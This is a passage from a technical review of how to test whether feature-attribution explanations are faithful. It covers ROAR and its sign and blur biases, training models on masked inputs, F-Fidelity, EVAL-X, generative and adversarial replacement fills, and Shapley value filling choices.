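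Cai and colleagues describe the same kind of leak in images and call it the sign issue. Many attribution methods give negative scores to parts that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts first, so the parts with the most negative scores stay in the image longest, even though they may be highly informative.

One example is a photograph from the class "kite", the bird of prey. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to parts of the bird, and those parts were still in the image after ROAR had removed 90% of the pixels. A negative score marks a part as evidence against "kite", but a part can get one even if it raises the network's raw score for that class.

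Suppose a classifier has two classes, kite and eagle, and gives a photograph these raw scores (all the numbers are invented):

| | Raw score for kite | Raw score for eagle | Probability of kite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the wing | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| With the wing | 3 | 2 | 0.73 |

The wing raises the score for kite by 1 and the score for eagle by 2. The probability of kite depends on the difference between the two scores, so the wing lowers that probability by 0.15 and gets a negative attribution. ROAR therefore leaves the wing in the kite photograph. In photographs of eagles, a similar wing counts as evidence for "eagle", so ROAR removes it. A new network can then learn that a visible wing means "kite", which was not true of the original photographs.

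The obvious remedy is to rank parts by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. In the kite experiment, retrained networks were 6% less accurate with this ranking than with random removal. Hooker and colleagues had already found that squaring the scores, which also removes the sign, made the three basic methods slightly better than random order. For guided backpropagation, squaring lowered the accuracy after 90% removal by about 8 percentage points.

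The sign issue explains much of why these methods did worse than random order, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad lowered accuracy to about 11%, because squaring alone had a much smaller effect.

### Keeping the best parts and adjusting the last layer

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring parts and remove the rest. This tests whether an explanation found influential features, without requiring it to find every feature that could help. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which trains the original network a little longer. The most restricted version, KAFT-C, trains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the usual training rounds, KAFT-C is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

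Freezing the earlier layers and retraining only the later ones keeps the tested network closer to the original. A network trained from scratch could learn to recognise reindeer by snow, even if the original network did not use it. With the earlier layers frozen, the retrained network can use the snow only if those layers already respond to it.

KAFT-C relies on a weaker form of the persistence assumption. The original label doesn't have to survive on the reduced image, because retraining can change how the last layer maps features to labels. But the frozen layers must still produce usable features from an image with most of its pixels missing. If they respond to the holes instead of the reindeer, retraining the last layer may not be enough.

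The researchers combined KAFT-C with a test that removes the parts with the largest absolute scores, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. Integrated gradients did best on all three small image datasets, with areas of 72.48, 20.03 and 21.67. The plain gradient scored 26.01, −1.44 and −0.41. Under ROAR, every method had scored below random on the same datasets, and the ranking of the methods had varied from one dataset to the next.

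They take the success of integrated gradients as a sign that the new tests work, because there are theoretical reasons to prefer this method. That is a weak check, since the tests are meant to check the theory. The method may also have an advantage because the test fills the removed areas with the method's own reference image, and Blücher and colleagues found that this kind of match can raise a score.

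On ImageNet, however, the test gave a result that the theory did not predict. Integrated gradients scored 21.50 for a ResNet-50 but only 3.31 for a Swin transformer, where its curves were almost the same as those for random pixels. One explanation that Cai and colleagues suggest is cancellation between features. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)²

at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated gradients moves both features from 0 to 1 together, so their difference is always zero and both get an attribution of zero. But setting either feature alone to zero changes the output from 0 to 1. A version that adds noise along the way scored about 30 on both networks, which fits this explanation. Cai and colleagues also suggest that the network's output may hardly change along most of the path, so the experiment doesn't settle the cause.

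### An advantage for blurry heat-maps

Even with the signs removed, ROAR seems to favour explanations that select compact regions. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) smoothed heat-maps with two standard image filters before running the test. The filters use only the heat-map, not the network or the photograph. One improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76.

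They also tested ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce the information that leaks through the shape of the removed area. Smoothing improved its scores in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons. Without smoothing, the sharpness of the heatmaps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy across methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

Song and colleagues base their argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. If Z stands for the network and the explanation method, A for the heat-map, Ã for the smoothed heat-map and X for the image, then

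I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, given the image. Smoothing therefore can't add information about the network, so a better ROAR score doesn't prove that a heat-map contains more of it.

They give an example with two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, in which the label is the value of the first pixel. An explanation highlights the first pixel half the time and the second pixel the other half, depending on a variable Z. The tester blanks the highlighted pixel, and a retrained model can still predict the label correctly 75% of the time. If the explanation is then processed so that it always highlights the first pixel, it reveals nothing about Z, but accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible ROAR result.

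This example proves that the two can differ, but it doesn't show that they often do. The processing improves the score only because it always selects the pixel that happens to contain the label. If the label were in the second pixel, the same processing would make the score worse.

The better scores in the smoothing experiments may reflect a real improvement too. A filter adds no information, but it can remove noise from a heat-map, as it can from a photograph, and this may make the ranking of pixels more accurate. Song and colleagues claim only that a better score is not enough evidence by itself.

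A comparison between two kinds of random deletion is more convincing. They removed either scattered pixels or one solid rectangle from photographs of birds, both chosen at random, and retrained the network:

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neither choice depends on the network, so the difference can't come from a better explanation. A rectangle can hide the whole bird, while scattered holes leave something visible everywhere. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

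Without retraining, the bias goes the other way, since Wang and Wang found that scattered deletions did more damage than large patches. Retraining gets the model used to scattered holes, but scattered holes and large patches still remove different amounts of information. For a heat-map that selects a solid region, random regions of a similar shape would therefore be a fairer baseline than random pixels.

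### Teaching the original model to expect gaps

Hase and colleagues avoid the problem of a substitute model by training the model they want to explain on reduced inputs from the start. They double each batch of training texts by adding a copy of every text with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. Each copy keeps the label of the full text. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and raised accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points.

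With this method, a tester can check an explanation of a single prediction made by the model in use, which ROAR can't do. But the extra training produces a different model, so someone who already has an ordinary model can't use the method to test that model's explanations.

The training changed the scores of other explanation methods as well as those of random search. The table shows the results on BoolQ, with probabilities out of 100. Parallel local search, a method by Hase and colleagues, starts from ten random rationales and repeatedly alters each one, keeping a change only if it improves the score.

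| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, trained on gaps | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 16.80 | 12.20 | 20.78 | 9.05 |
| LIME | 52.02 | 36.25 | 2.15 | −1.56 |
| Random search | 55.78 | 31.62 | −0.58 | −2.51 |
| Parallel local search | 72.78 | 47.80 | −1.17 | −3.52 |

The best comprehensiveness score fell by about 25 points, or a third. Hase and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution inputs can heavily influence the scores, and that it would be a mistake to prefer an ordinary model because its explanations score higher. The fall is good evidence that a high score depends on how a model learned to treat gaps, as well as on the words the explanation selects.

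The scores of 72.78 and 47.80 come from different models, and the search found different rationales for each, so the difference doesn't show that 25 points of the original score were due to strangeness and the rest to evidence. On BoolQ, sufficiency also improved while comprehensiveness fell. The new models' confidence therefore dropped less both when the tester kept only the rationale and when the tester removed it, as it should after training on copies with unchanged labels.

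LIME scored lower than random search on comprehensiveness with the ordinary models, but higher with the new ones. This fits the idea that a search can exploit unfamiliar fragments, but the margins are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

Training a model on texts with words deleted makes the persistence assumption true more often, since it rewards the model for keeping its label when the remaining text still contains the evidence. It doesn't guarantee the assumption, because a well-trained model should learn how likely each label is given the remaining words, and those words can point to a different label from the full text. For example, if the tester deletes the word "not", no amount of this training will enable the model to detect that it was there.

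Hase and colleagues never removed words from queries, so their method as they used it wouldn't help with "Where is" either. Adding shortened queries to the training data could make a ranker accept the Madrid document, but the tester would then be explaining a ranker that had learned to handle fragments, as with PaRM.

### Language models designed for masking

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extend this approach to any amount of masking. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They report that RoBERTa models trained this way perform as well on unmasked texts as normally trained ones.

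Random masking rarely produces some of the inputs that a deletion test creates. If four words in a 20-word review express an opinion, masking four words at random will remove exactly those four once in 4,845 tries on average. An explanation might select them every time. The model may therefore have seen many reviews with four words missing, but hardly any missing all their opinion words and nothing else.

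Madsen and colleagues check for this by recording the usual range of the model's internal values on randomly masked texts, then testing whether texts masked by an explanation produce values outside that range. Values outside the range are useful evidence that the deletion test has gone wrong. Finding none is weaker evidence that it worked because, as they acknowledge, a statistical test can't prove that an input is normal.

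The test masks the tokens that an explanation method ranks as most important, recomputes the explanation on what is left, and masks more. The method passes if the model performs worse than it does under random masking. This is Recursive ROAR without the retraining, so all the results describe the same model.

The test covered 16 datasets and nine attribution methods. Methods that mask words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. This may be partly because training on masked texts improves any explanation computed from them, and partly because these methods and the test both use masking. One of the nine methods searches directly for the masking order that gives the best score, so its success is little evidence that the score measures the right thing.

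Retraining this way makes reduced inputs familiar to the model and provides a check on how familiar they are, but it doesn't make the persistence assumption true. The test doesn't need every label to persist, because it compares average performance with the average under random masking. But if a reduced text changes meaning, the drop in performance still reflects both the lost evidence and a new reading of the remaining words.

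### Removing only a little at a time

F-Fidelity combines random masking during training with a limit on how much the tester removes. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the original model on inputs that have lost up to a chosen share of their parts, β. During the test, they remove a random sample of the parts that the explanation selected, never exceeding the limit used in training. If the input has N parts, the explanation selects s of them and the tester would normally remove a fraction α of those, then the fraction actually removed is

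the smaller of α and βN / s

If an image has 100 patches and β = 0.1, the copy was fine-tuned on images with at most ten patches missing. If an explanation selects 40 patches and α is 0.5, the tester would normally remove 20. The limit lowers the fraction to 10/40, so the tester removes ten. The tester repeats this with different random samples and averages the results to score the explanation. One fine-tuned copy is enough to compare every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

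To check the test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to a heat-map from an established method, assuming that more noise makes an explanation worse. The table shows how well each test recovered the assumed order of quality on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, when the tester removed the important parts. A value of 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. Grad-CAM produces smooth, blob-like heat-maps.

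| Test | Noisy versions of SmoothGrad-Squared | Noisy versions of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| Limited removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Noisier versions of Grad-CAM scored better under ordinary deletion. This is expected, because noise breaks a compact region into scattered holes, which do the most damage when the model isn't retrained. Fine-tuning corrected most of the problem. For SmoothGrad-Squared, removing less of the input was enough, without fine-tuning.

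The ROAR result for Grad-CAM is harder to explain. Song and colleagues found that ROAR gives blurry heat-maps better scores, so the versions with less noise should have scored better. Zheng and colleagues suggest that information leaks or problems in training the new networks may be responsible. Song and colleagues also found that smoothing had no clear effect on Grad-CAM, so the bias towards blurriness may not apply to every method.

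The problem also depended on the direction of the test and the type of model. When Zheng and colleagues removed the least important parts of the photographs, all four tests recovered the correct overall order. With an LSTM on film-review sentences, ordinary deletion was already almost perfect, and F-Fidelity could not improve on it.

F-Fidelity's fine-tuning only makes reduced inputs familiar to the model. Its limit on how much is removed should make it safer to assume that relevance survives removal, since a small cut is less likely to change what the input means. But deleting a single "not" can reverse the meaning, and removing a small share of repeated evidence may have no effect.

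### A separate judge

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with systems in which one network selects a few features and another predicts the label from them. If the two networks are trained together, they can develop a code in which the choice of features conveys the label. In one experiment, the first network selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the second identified the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel's value doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit. The first network had recognised the digit and used the pixel's position to pass on the answer.

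ROAR could not be relied on to expose such a code, because networks retrained on the selected features can learn it too. Jethani and colleagues therefore propose EVAL-X, a separate evaluator trained on random selections. Each feature has a 50% chance of staying in, and the training maximises the average of

log q(y | x_r)

where x_r is the randomly reduced input, y is the correct label, and q is the probability the evaluator gives to that label. The positions of the remaining pixels have nothing to do with the digit during this training, so the evaluator has no chance to learn the code. If an explanation contains a single meaningless pixel, the evaluator should do badly. A sharp fall in accuracy compared with the original system is a warning that the explanation encodes the answer.

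Hsia and colleagues found a way to pass this test without explaining anything. They first get the model's predicted label for a film review. For every word in the review, they then calculate

how often the word appears in reviews with that label / how often it appears in the other reviews

and present the words with the highest ratios as the explanation. If the prediction is "positive", for instance, "superb" will probably rank highly. This method never examines how the model arrived at its prediction, so it would give the same explanation for any model that predicted the same label.

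The original classifier was 92.5% accurate. Given only these words, the evaluator reached 61.5% with one word and 77.6% with five, so it detected the trick at those lengths. With ten words it reached 83.7%, within the 10% drop that Hsia and colleagues allowed before counting an explanation as a code. With 100 words it reached 92.4%, nearly matching the classifier.

The trick is even easier with access to the evaluator, because one can try words one at a time and select any that produces the desired label. Without access, Hsia and colleagues trained their own copies of the evaluator and used the copies' votes to select words. With 100 words, this gave an accuracy of 91%.

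If the purpose is to check whether an explanation supports the label, it is fair for EVAL-X to accept "superb", because the word is real evidence that a review is positive and not an arbitrary code like the position of a pixel. But EVAL-X avoids the persistence assumption about the original model by leaving that model out of the test, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. If one classifier labels a review positive because of "superb" and another because of the director's name, EVAL-X gives the explanation "superb" the same score for both.

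## Does replacing parts instead of deleting them repair the test?

A tester can have a generator paint grass over a dog instead of covering it with a black square. The classifier then gets an ordinary-looking photograph without a dog, so a black square can't explain a fall in its score. Replacement makes the inputs more natural, but the new content should also contain no evidence for the old label or any other. Generators don't reliably produce such content, and some versions of the test deliberately add evidence for another label.

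### Averaging over likely words

For text, the simplest version is marginalising, which did worst in the comparison of removal operators by Hase and colleagues. A language model reads the text with a gap at word i and gives each possible word w a probability, p(w | rest). The classifier scores the text with each of these words in place, and the tester takes the average:

score without word i = sum over words w of p(w | rest) × f(y | rest with w)

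Here f is the classifier's probability for its original label y. Take the two-word review "terrible film", which a classifier calls negative with a probability of 0.95. The tester removes "terrible", and the language model suggests three words for the gap (all the numbers are invented):

| Word in the gap | Language model's probability | Classifier's probability of "negative" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
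| great | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| terrible | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| short | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.100 |

The average is 0.41, so removing "terrible" lowers the score by 0.54. But most of that 0.41 comes from "terrible", which the language model put back. If the tester excludes that word and rescales the other two probabilities, the average is 0.18 and the score falls by 0.77.

This gets worse in longer texts, because the language model can often guess the missing word from context. In "I hated this terrible film", it might give "terrible" a probability of 0.9 and "great" 0.1. Suppose a classifier reads only the adjective, and scores the sentence 0.95 with "terrible" and 0.05 with "great". Its average score after replacement is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, a fall of just 0.09, even though it used nothing else in the sentence.

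Although "terrible" adds little to the sentence once the reader has seen "hated", this classifier ignored "hated", so the redundancy doesn't justify the low score. A worse language model, less able to guess "terrible", would also have made the word look more important to the same classifier.

### Rebuilding the image and steering it away from the class

A generator that fills holes in photographs can put back evidence in the same way. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, make this objection to earlier generated fills and try to prevent it. Their test, FUD, removes the least important pixels first, so high confidence counts in an attribution's favour, as in a sufficiency test. It works like this:

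1. Keep the highest-ranked pixels and fill the rest of the image with random noise.
2. Refine the filled area with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps. Copy the kept pixels back after every step.
3. During the last 5% of the steps, also push the filled area away from the original class.
4. Run the classifier on the finished image.

In the last steps, the filled area moves in the direction

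∇ log p(image) − ∇ log p(class | image)

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The first term makes the image more realistic, and the second makes the classifier less confident in the original class. Zhu and colleagues leave out the second term at the start because a classifier's gradient means little when the image is mostly noise.

They tested 11 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used an automatic detector to tell the altered images from real ones. A detector score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, so lower is better. For a ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.90 on images from the usual deletion and insertion tests and 0.69 on images from FUD. ROAD, which fills holes by simple interpolation from nearby pixels, was almost as good at 0.71. On a vision transformer, FUD's lead was larger, with 0.65 against ROAD's 0.76.

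The new fill also changed the ranking of the attribution methods. ISA ranked first of the 11 on insertion but tenth on FUD. Confidence fell more steadily as FUD removed more of the image, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of reliability.

When FUD rebuilt images after removing half the pixels, chosen by integrated gradients, the results scored 0.948 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical to the original. Zhu and colleagues count this as high fidelity, but it is a concern for a deletion test because the generator may have restored most of what the tester removed.

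If so, the steering must cause much of the drop in the classifier's confidence. It can do this without removing anything a person would notice, because tiny changes along a classifier's gradient are a standard way to fool it. Confidence might then fall steadily only because a larger filled area gives the steering more pixels to change. Zhu and colleagues found that the classifier's confidence did not track the share of the image kept until the steering started. But the last traces of noise disappear in those same steps, so this doesn't show that the steering is the cause.

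A random baseline would help here, but the published table of FUD scores doesn't include one. Zhu and colleagues decided against a version that keeps the unimportant pixels, partly because the steering would amplify adversarial effects.

### Painting in the runner-up

Another approach is to deliberately add evidence for a second class and test whether the classifier switches to that class. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) remove the 10% to 50% of an image that an attribution rates most important. They then fill the holes with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using the name of the classifier's second-ranked class as the prompt. If the classifier's top prediction for a photograph is "cat" and its second is "fox", the prompt is "fox".

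The attribution scores only if the classifier's answer changes to "fox". A change to "jigsaw puzzle" scores zero, so many of the bizarre predictions that black squares cause no longer count. The test then checks where the attribution method finds evidence for "fox" in the new image. If 80% of that evidence is inside the painted area or where the method had already found evidence for "fox", the attribution scores 0.8 instead of 1.

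Cohen and colleagues measured how far the average attribution method scored from a random one, after rescaling each test's scores to run from 0 to 1. These are the results for three convolutional networks:

| What fills the removed area | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deleted pixels) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
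| Inpainted runner-up | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

On a vision transformer, inpainting scored 0.57 and the average colour 0.54, so the generator added little there.

The better separation is an advantage, but it may not come entirely from detecting evidence better. For example, a heat-map might wrongly highlight the grass in a photo of a cat on a large lawn. Stable Diffusion can paint a fox on the grass, and the classifier may then label the image "fox" even though the cat is still visible. The heat-map passes the test because the area it highlighted was large enough to hold a fox. Cohen and colleagues replace at most 50% of the image because larger holes often let the generator add another object, but a fox can fit in a smaller hole.

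Compact heat-maps probably also have an advantage. Stable Diffusion fills in scattered single pixels poorly, so the test first averages every heat-map into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. SmoothGrad, which highlights scattered pixels, ranked first on the convolutional networks with every older fill, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranked first with inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that scattered holes had inflated SmoothGrad's earlier scores, which fits what Wang and Wang found about small patches. But the averaging may also have blurred away any accurate detail in SmoothGrad's heat-maps.

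The check on where the new evidence lies is partly circular, because the attribution method under test produces both maps that the check compares. The generator also limits which images the test can use. Cohen and colleagues kept a class only if the classifier recognised at least half of 20 generated pictures of it, which left 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for the ResNet.

When inpainting's rankings differed from those of the older tests, the 22 participants in one study strongly preferred the heat-maps that inpainting ranked highest. Cohen and colleagues treat this as support for both plausibility and faithfulness, but a test of human judgement can support only plausibility.

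### Editors that rewrite text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, do something similar with text. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The editor then gets the text with the 10% most important tokens masked, along with the classifier's second-choice label. If the rewritten text doesn't flip the classifier's answer, the tester masks another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. A better attribution should need fewer masked tokens to flip the answer.

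They explained two versions of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. One had extra training on each dataset, and the other was an off-the-shelf model that follows instructions. A text counted as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original texts. These are the shares for film-review sentences with the off-the-shelf model:

| How the tester replaced the tokens | Chosen by gradient size | Chosen by KernelSHAP |
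|---|---|---|
| Three editors | 1.4–8.3% | 1.7–6.4% |
| Cutting | 19.9% | 81.4% |
| Mask token | 94.8% | 98.5% |

For the version with extra training, the share was below 3% with every operator, even mask tokens. The low share doesn't prove that the model's answers to damaged text are sound. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that such training can erase the general knowledge of language needed to detect odd text, so the detector may have stopped working.

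The random baseline is more informative. On the film-review sentences, with one of the editors and the specially trained model, attributions based on gradient size required masking an average of 33.5% of the tokens, compared with 44.6% for random choice and 45.7% for integrated gradients. With the off-the-shelf model, no method consistently beat random choice on a set of news articles.

The three editors ranked the attribution methods similarly for the off-the-shelf model, while cutting and masking gave rankings that agreed poorly. The editors' agreement suggests that small differences in the generator don't affect the rankings much. But all three learned the same task from the same kind of training examples, so they may share the same faults.

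One likely fault is that an editor can fill a gap with a word unrelated to the one it replaces. In "The film is really good", the word "really" contributes little to the label, but an editor that replaces it with "not" can flip the answer. An attribution that ranked "really" first would then look excellent, even if the classifier had relied on "good". The flip shows that a new word in that position can change the meaning, not that the original word was evidence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

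### A fluent replacement can ask a different question

Even an ideal generator wouldn't make the persistence assumption true. Replacing one word in "Where is SIGIR 2022" can produce "When is SIGIR 2022", which is as natural as the original. A document that says only that the conference will be in Madrid doesn't answer the new query, so a good ranker should reject it, even though the document still contains "Madrid" and the query is well within the ranker's training distribution.

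A replacement always adds something, and the added words can change what counts as an answer, so the substitution test for rankers puts "CIKM 2022" in both the document and the query.

Sufficiency tests of classifiers have the same problem. Suppose the rationale for classifying a film review as positive is "gorgeous" and "witty", and a generator writes new text around those words. It might produce an ordinary sentence from a negative review, such as "The trailer was gorgeous and witty, but the film is a bore". If the classifier labels this text negative, the tester has no reason to conclude that the rationale was incomplete.

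In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) show how confusing a model differs from changing the question it is asked. They asked a small Gemma model to judge whether statements were logical, and altered the words that made a statement illogical. When they added random noise to the words' internal representations, the model gave the two answers similar probabilities. When they swapped in the words from a logical version of the same statement, it switched to the other answer.

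Yeo and colleagues prefer the swap because it avoids out-of-distribution inputs and lets them control what changes. That seems right for showing that the answer depends on those words. But the model's new answer is correct for the new statement, so the swap can't show what the model would have done if the old words were just absent. Ordinary text may have no natural input that corresponds to their absence. ICE's filler words, taken from other texts, have the opposite weakness, since they seldom form a sensible question.

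### Swapping in adversarial values

A fill can also reveal information through its outline. If a tester removes a bird and interpolates the colours from the surrounding sky, a smooth bird-shaped area may remain. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, warn that the shape and position of the removed area can leak information, as can the rebuilt content. A diffusion model might leak more by drawing a bird back in, because the shape of the hole is a strong cue.

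Hsieh and colleagues' method, published in May 2026, avoids visible holes. The tester first makes an adversarial copy of the whole input by repeatedly nudging every value in the direction that increases the classifier's error, within a fixed distance of the original. Hsieh and colleagues choose this distance so that accuracy on complete adversarial copies falls to about the level of guessing. To "remove" a part, the tester replaces its values with those from the adversarial copy and leaves the rest of the input alone. An attribution does well if replacing its top-ranked parts reduces accuracy more than replacing its lowest-ranked ones.

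Researchers compared AIM with replacement by zeros and by interpolation on images, sound recordings and EEG (recordings of electrical activity in the brain). The rankings of explanation methods sometimes differed sharply between operators. On audio spectrograms, the methods that ranked best under zeros or interpolation were among the worst under AIM.

Hsieh and colleagues judge the operators partly by consistency. They rank the explanation methods once by removing important parts first and once by removing unimportant parts first, and check whether the rankings agree. AIM was the most consistent in 30 of 48 settings, interpolation in 10 and zeros in 8. On images, AIM led in only five settings and interpolation in four. They caution that consistency alone doesn't prove a lack of bias, since interpolation may score well by leaving usable information in the input.

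Their other check measures only how noisy each operator's scores are, so it can't detect an operator that makes every input strange. They give each operator a random ranking and measure the gap in scores between removing the top-ranked parts and removing the bottom-ranked parts. AIM usually had the smallest gap, which they interpret as less bias from masking. But the first ten parts of a random order are as random as the last ten, so the average gap must be zero for every operator, even a very bad one. Any gap that remains comes from having too few random draws.

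AIM also changes what the test measures. Giving the bird's pixels adversarial values leaves the bird plainly visible but adds a faint pattern designed to mislead this particular classifier, so the score measures where the classifier is easy to attack. Those places may overlap with the evidence it normally uses, but Hsieh and colleagues don't establish that they do. They suggest future tests on synthetic data with known relevant features. Their experiments don't include language models.

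### Discounting strange inputs

If no replacement is neutral, the tester could keep the same way of altering inputs and give less weight to results from the strangest ones. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) calculate an inlier score for each altered image. They use the scores mainly to improve explanation methods that alter inputs, such as RISE and LIME, and extend the idea to faithfulness tests.

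Let h be the highest similarity between a network's internal features for an image and its stored pattern for any class. The inlier score is

s = (h for the altered image − h for a grey image) / (h for the original − h for a grey image)

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. They then multiply the classifier's probability by s. If h is 0.8 for the original, 0.2 for plain grey and 0.5 for the altered image, s is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.45.

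This makes sense when the danger is an overconfident answer to a strange image, but applying the multiplication directly to comprehensiveness would distort the score. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 both before and after the tester removes the rationale, so comprehensiveness is zero. Halving the second probability because the altered image is strange would raise comprehensiveness to 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. It would be safer to leave the probabilities alone and use s to weight each altered image in an average.

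Even then, s does not distinguish strange inputs from inputs that lack evidence for any class. A photograph of an empty sky is natural, but it may not resemble any of the classes, so its inlier score could be low. Cleanly removing a bird from a photograph of the sky would have the same effect. If a ranker's test gave "Where is" a weight close to zero, the tester would avoid a misleading result but still not know which part of the document answers "Where is".

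### Removing words partially

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, soften the removal itself. A language model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. Their method sets some of those numbers to zero at random, with a probability that depends on the word's attribution score a, which runs from 0 to 1:

- for sufficiency, each number survives with probability a
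- for comprehensiveness, each number survives with probability 1 − a

A word with a score of 0.8 therefore keeps about 80% of its vector in the sufficiency test and 20% in the comprehensiveness test. The tester doesn't have to choose a rationale length. The test can also distinguish two attributions that select the same top words but score them differently, which ordinary deletion can't do.

To compare the old and new measures, they counted how often each one scored a real attribution above a random one. Across five attribution methods and four datasets, the rate rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Chance would be 0.5, so the new comprehensiveness is only slightly better than chance and the new sufficiency is worse, though this may be partly because ties count as failures. On news articles, soft sufficiency did worse than the ordinary version,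 at 0.294 against 0.385.

Zhao and Aletras argue that partial removal is more robust because it doesn't erase whole words. But they don't measure whether the resulting inputs are closer to the training data, and a vector with a fifth of its numbers set to zero doesn't represent any word.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) identify another flaw in the method, which they found in a later version for text-generating models. That version keeps or zeroes each word's whole vector at random, with the attribution score as the probability of keeping it. An attribution with generally high scores therefore keeps more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. Random scores also got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher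 is better in this version, compared with 0.086 to 0.089 for the four methods.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target π:

average of s₁^α, …, s_m^α = π

where s₁ to s_m are the scores of the m words. For a two-word text with scores of 0.64 and 0.04, the average is 0.34. With α = ½ the scores become 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The order of the words stays the same, and every attribution method now keeps the same expected amount of text. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

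After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, Llama and Mistral. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat at least two of the eight attribution methods on each model. The methods outperformed random scores only when the target was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the attributions put the top words in the wrong order. They also acknowledge that text with zeroed vectors may still be unlike anything a model normally reads.

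## Which test fits which question about a model?

Training on gaps, realistic replacements and partial removal all aim to make reduced inputs less strange. Some researchers consider this unnecessary. They think an explanation describes the function that a model computes, which has an output for every input, however odd. Others want an explanation to describe how the model behaves on real data, so they see its outputs on impossible inputs as noise.

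The two sides have argued mainly about Shapley values, the shares of credit that SHAP and RankSHAP calculate. A Shapley value depends on what the model would output given only some of the features, so the tester has to choose values for the rest. The interventional version draws these values from the data regardless of the features that stay, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match those features. If the tester keeps an applicant's age of 20 and removes the years of employment, the interventional version might fill in 30 years, but the conditional version would not.

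### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version with a tiny example. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always have the same value. The model simply returns x₁. For the input x₁ = x₂ = 1, the model's average output is:

| Features the tester keeps | Interventional fill | Conditional fill |
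|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of the gain from adding it to the empty set and the gain from adding it to x₁. The interventional version gives (0 + 0)/2 = 0. The conditional version gives (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, the same as for x₁, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

Deletion tests have the same problem. With the conditional fill, removing x₁ leaves the output at 1, because x₂ determines the missing value. So x₁, the only feature the model uses, has a comprehensiveness of zero, while x₂ alone has a sufficiency of zero, which is a perfect score. The interventional fill gives x₁ a comprehensiveness of 0.5 and x₂ zero, which is correct for this function, but it requires running the model on x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs.

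Janzing and colleagues accept such inputs because they treat a model's input values as causes of its output. Someone who sees that x₂ is 1 can infer that x₁ is 1 too, but setting x₂ to 1 by hand doesn't change x₁. On this view, a feature's effect is how the output changes when someone changes that feature and leaves the others alone.

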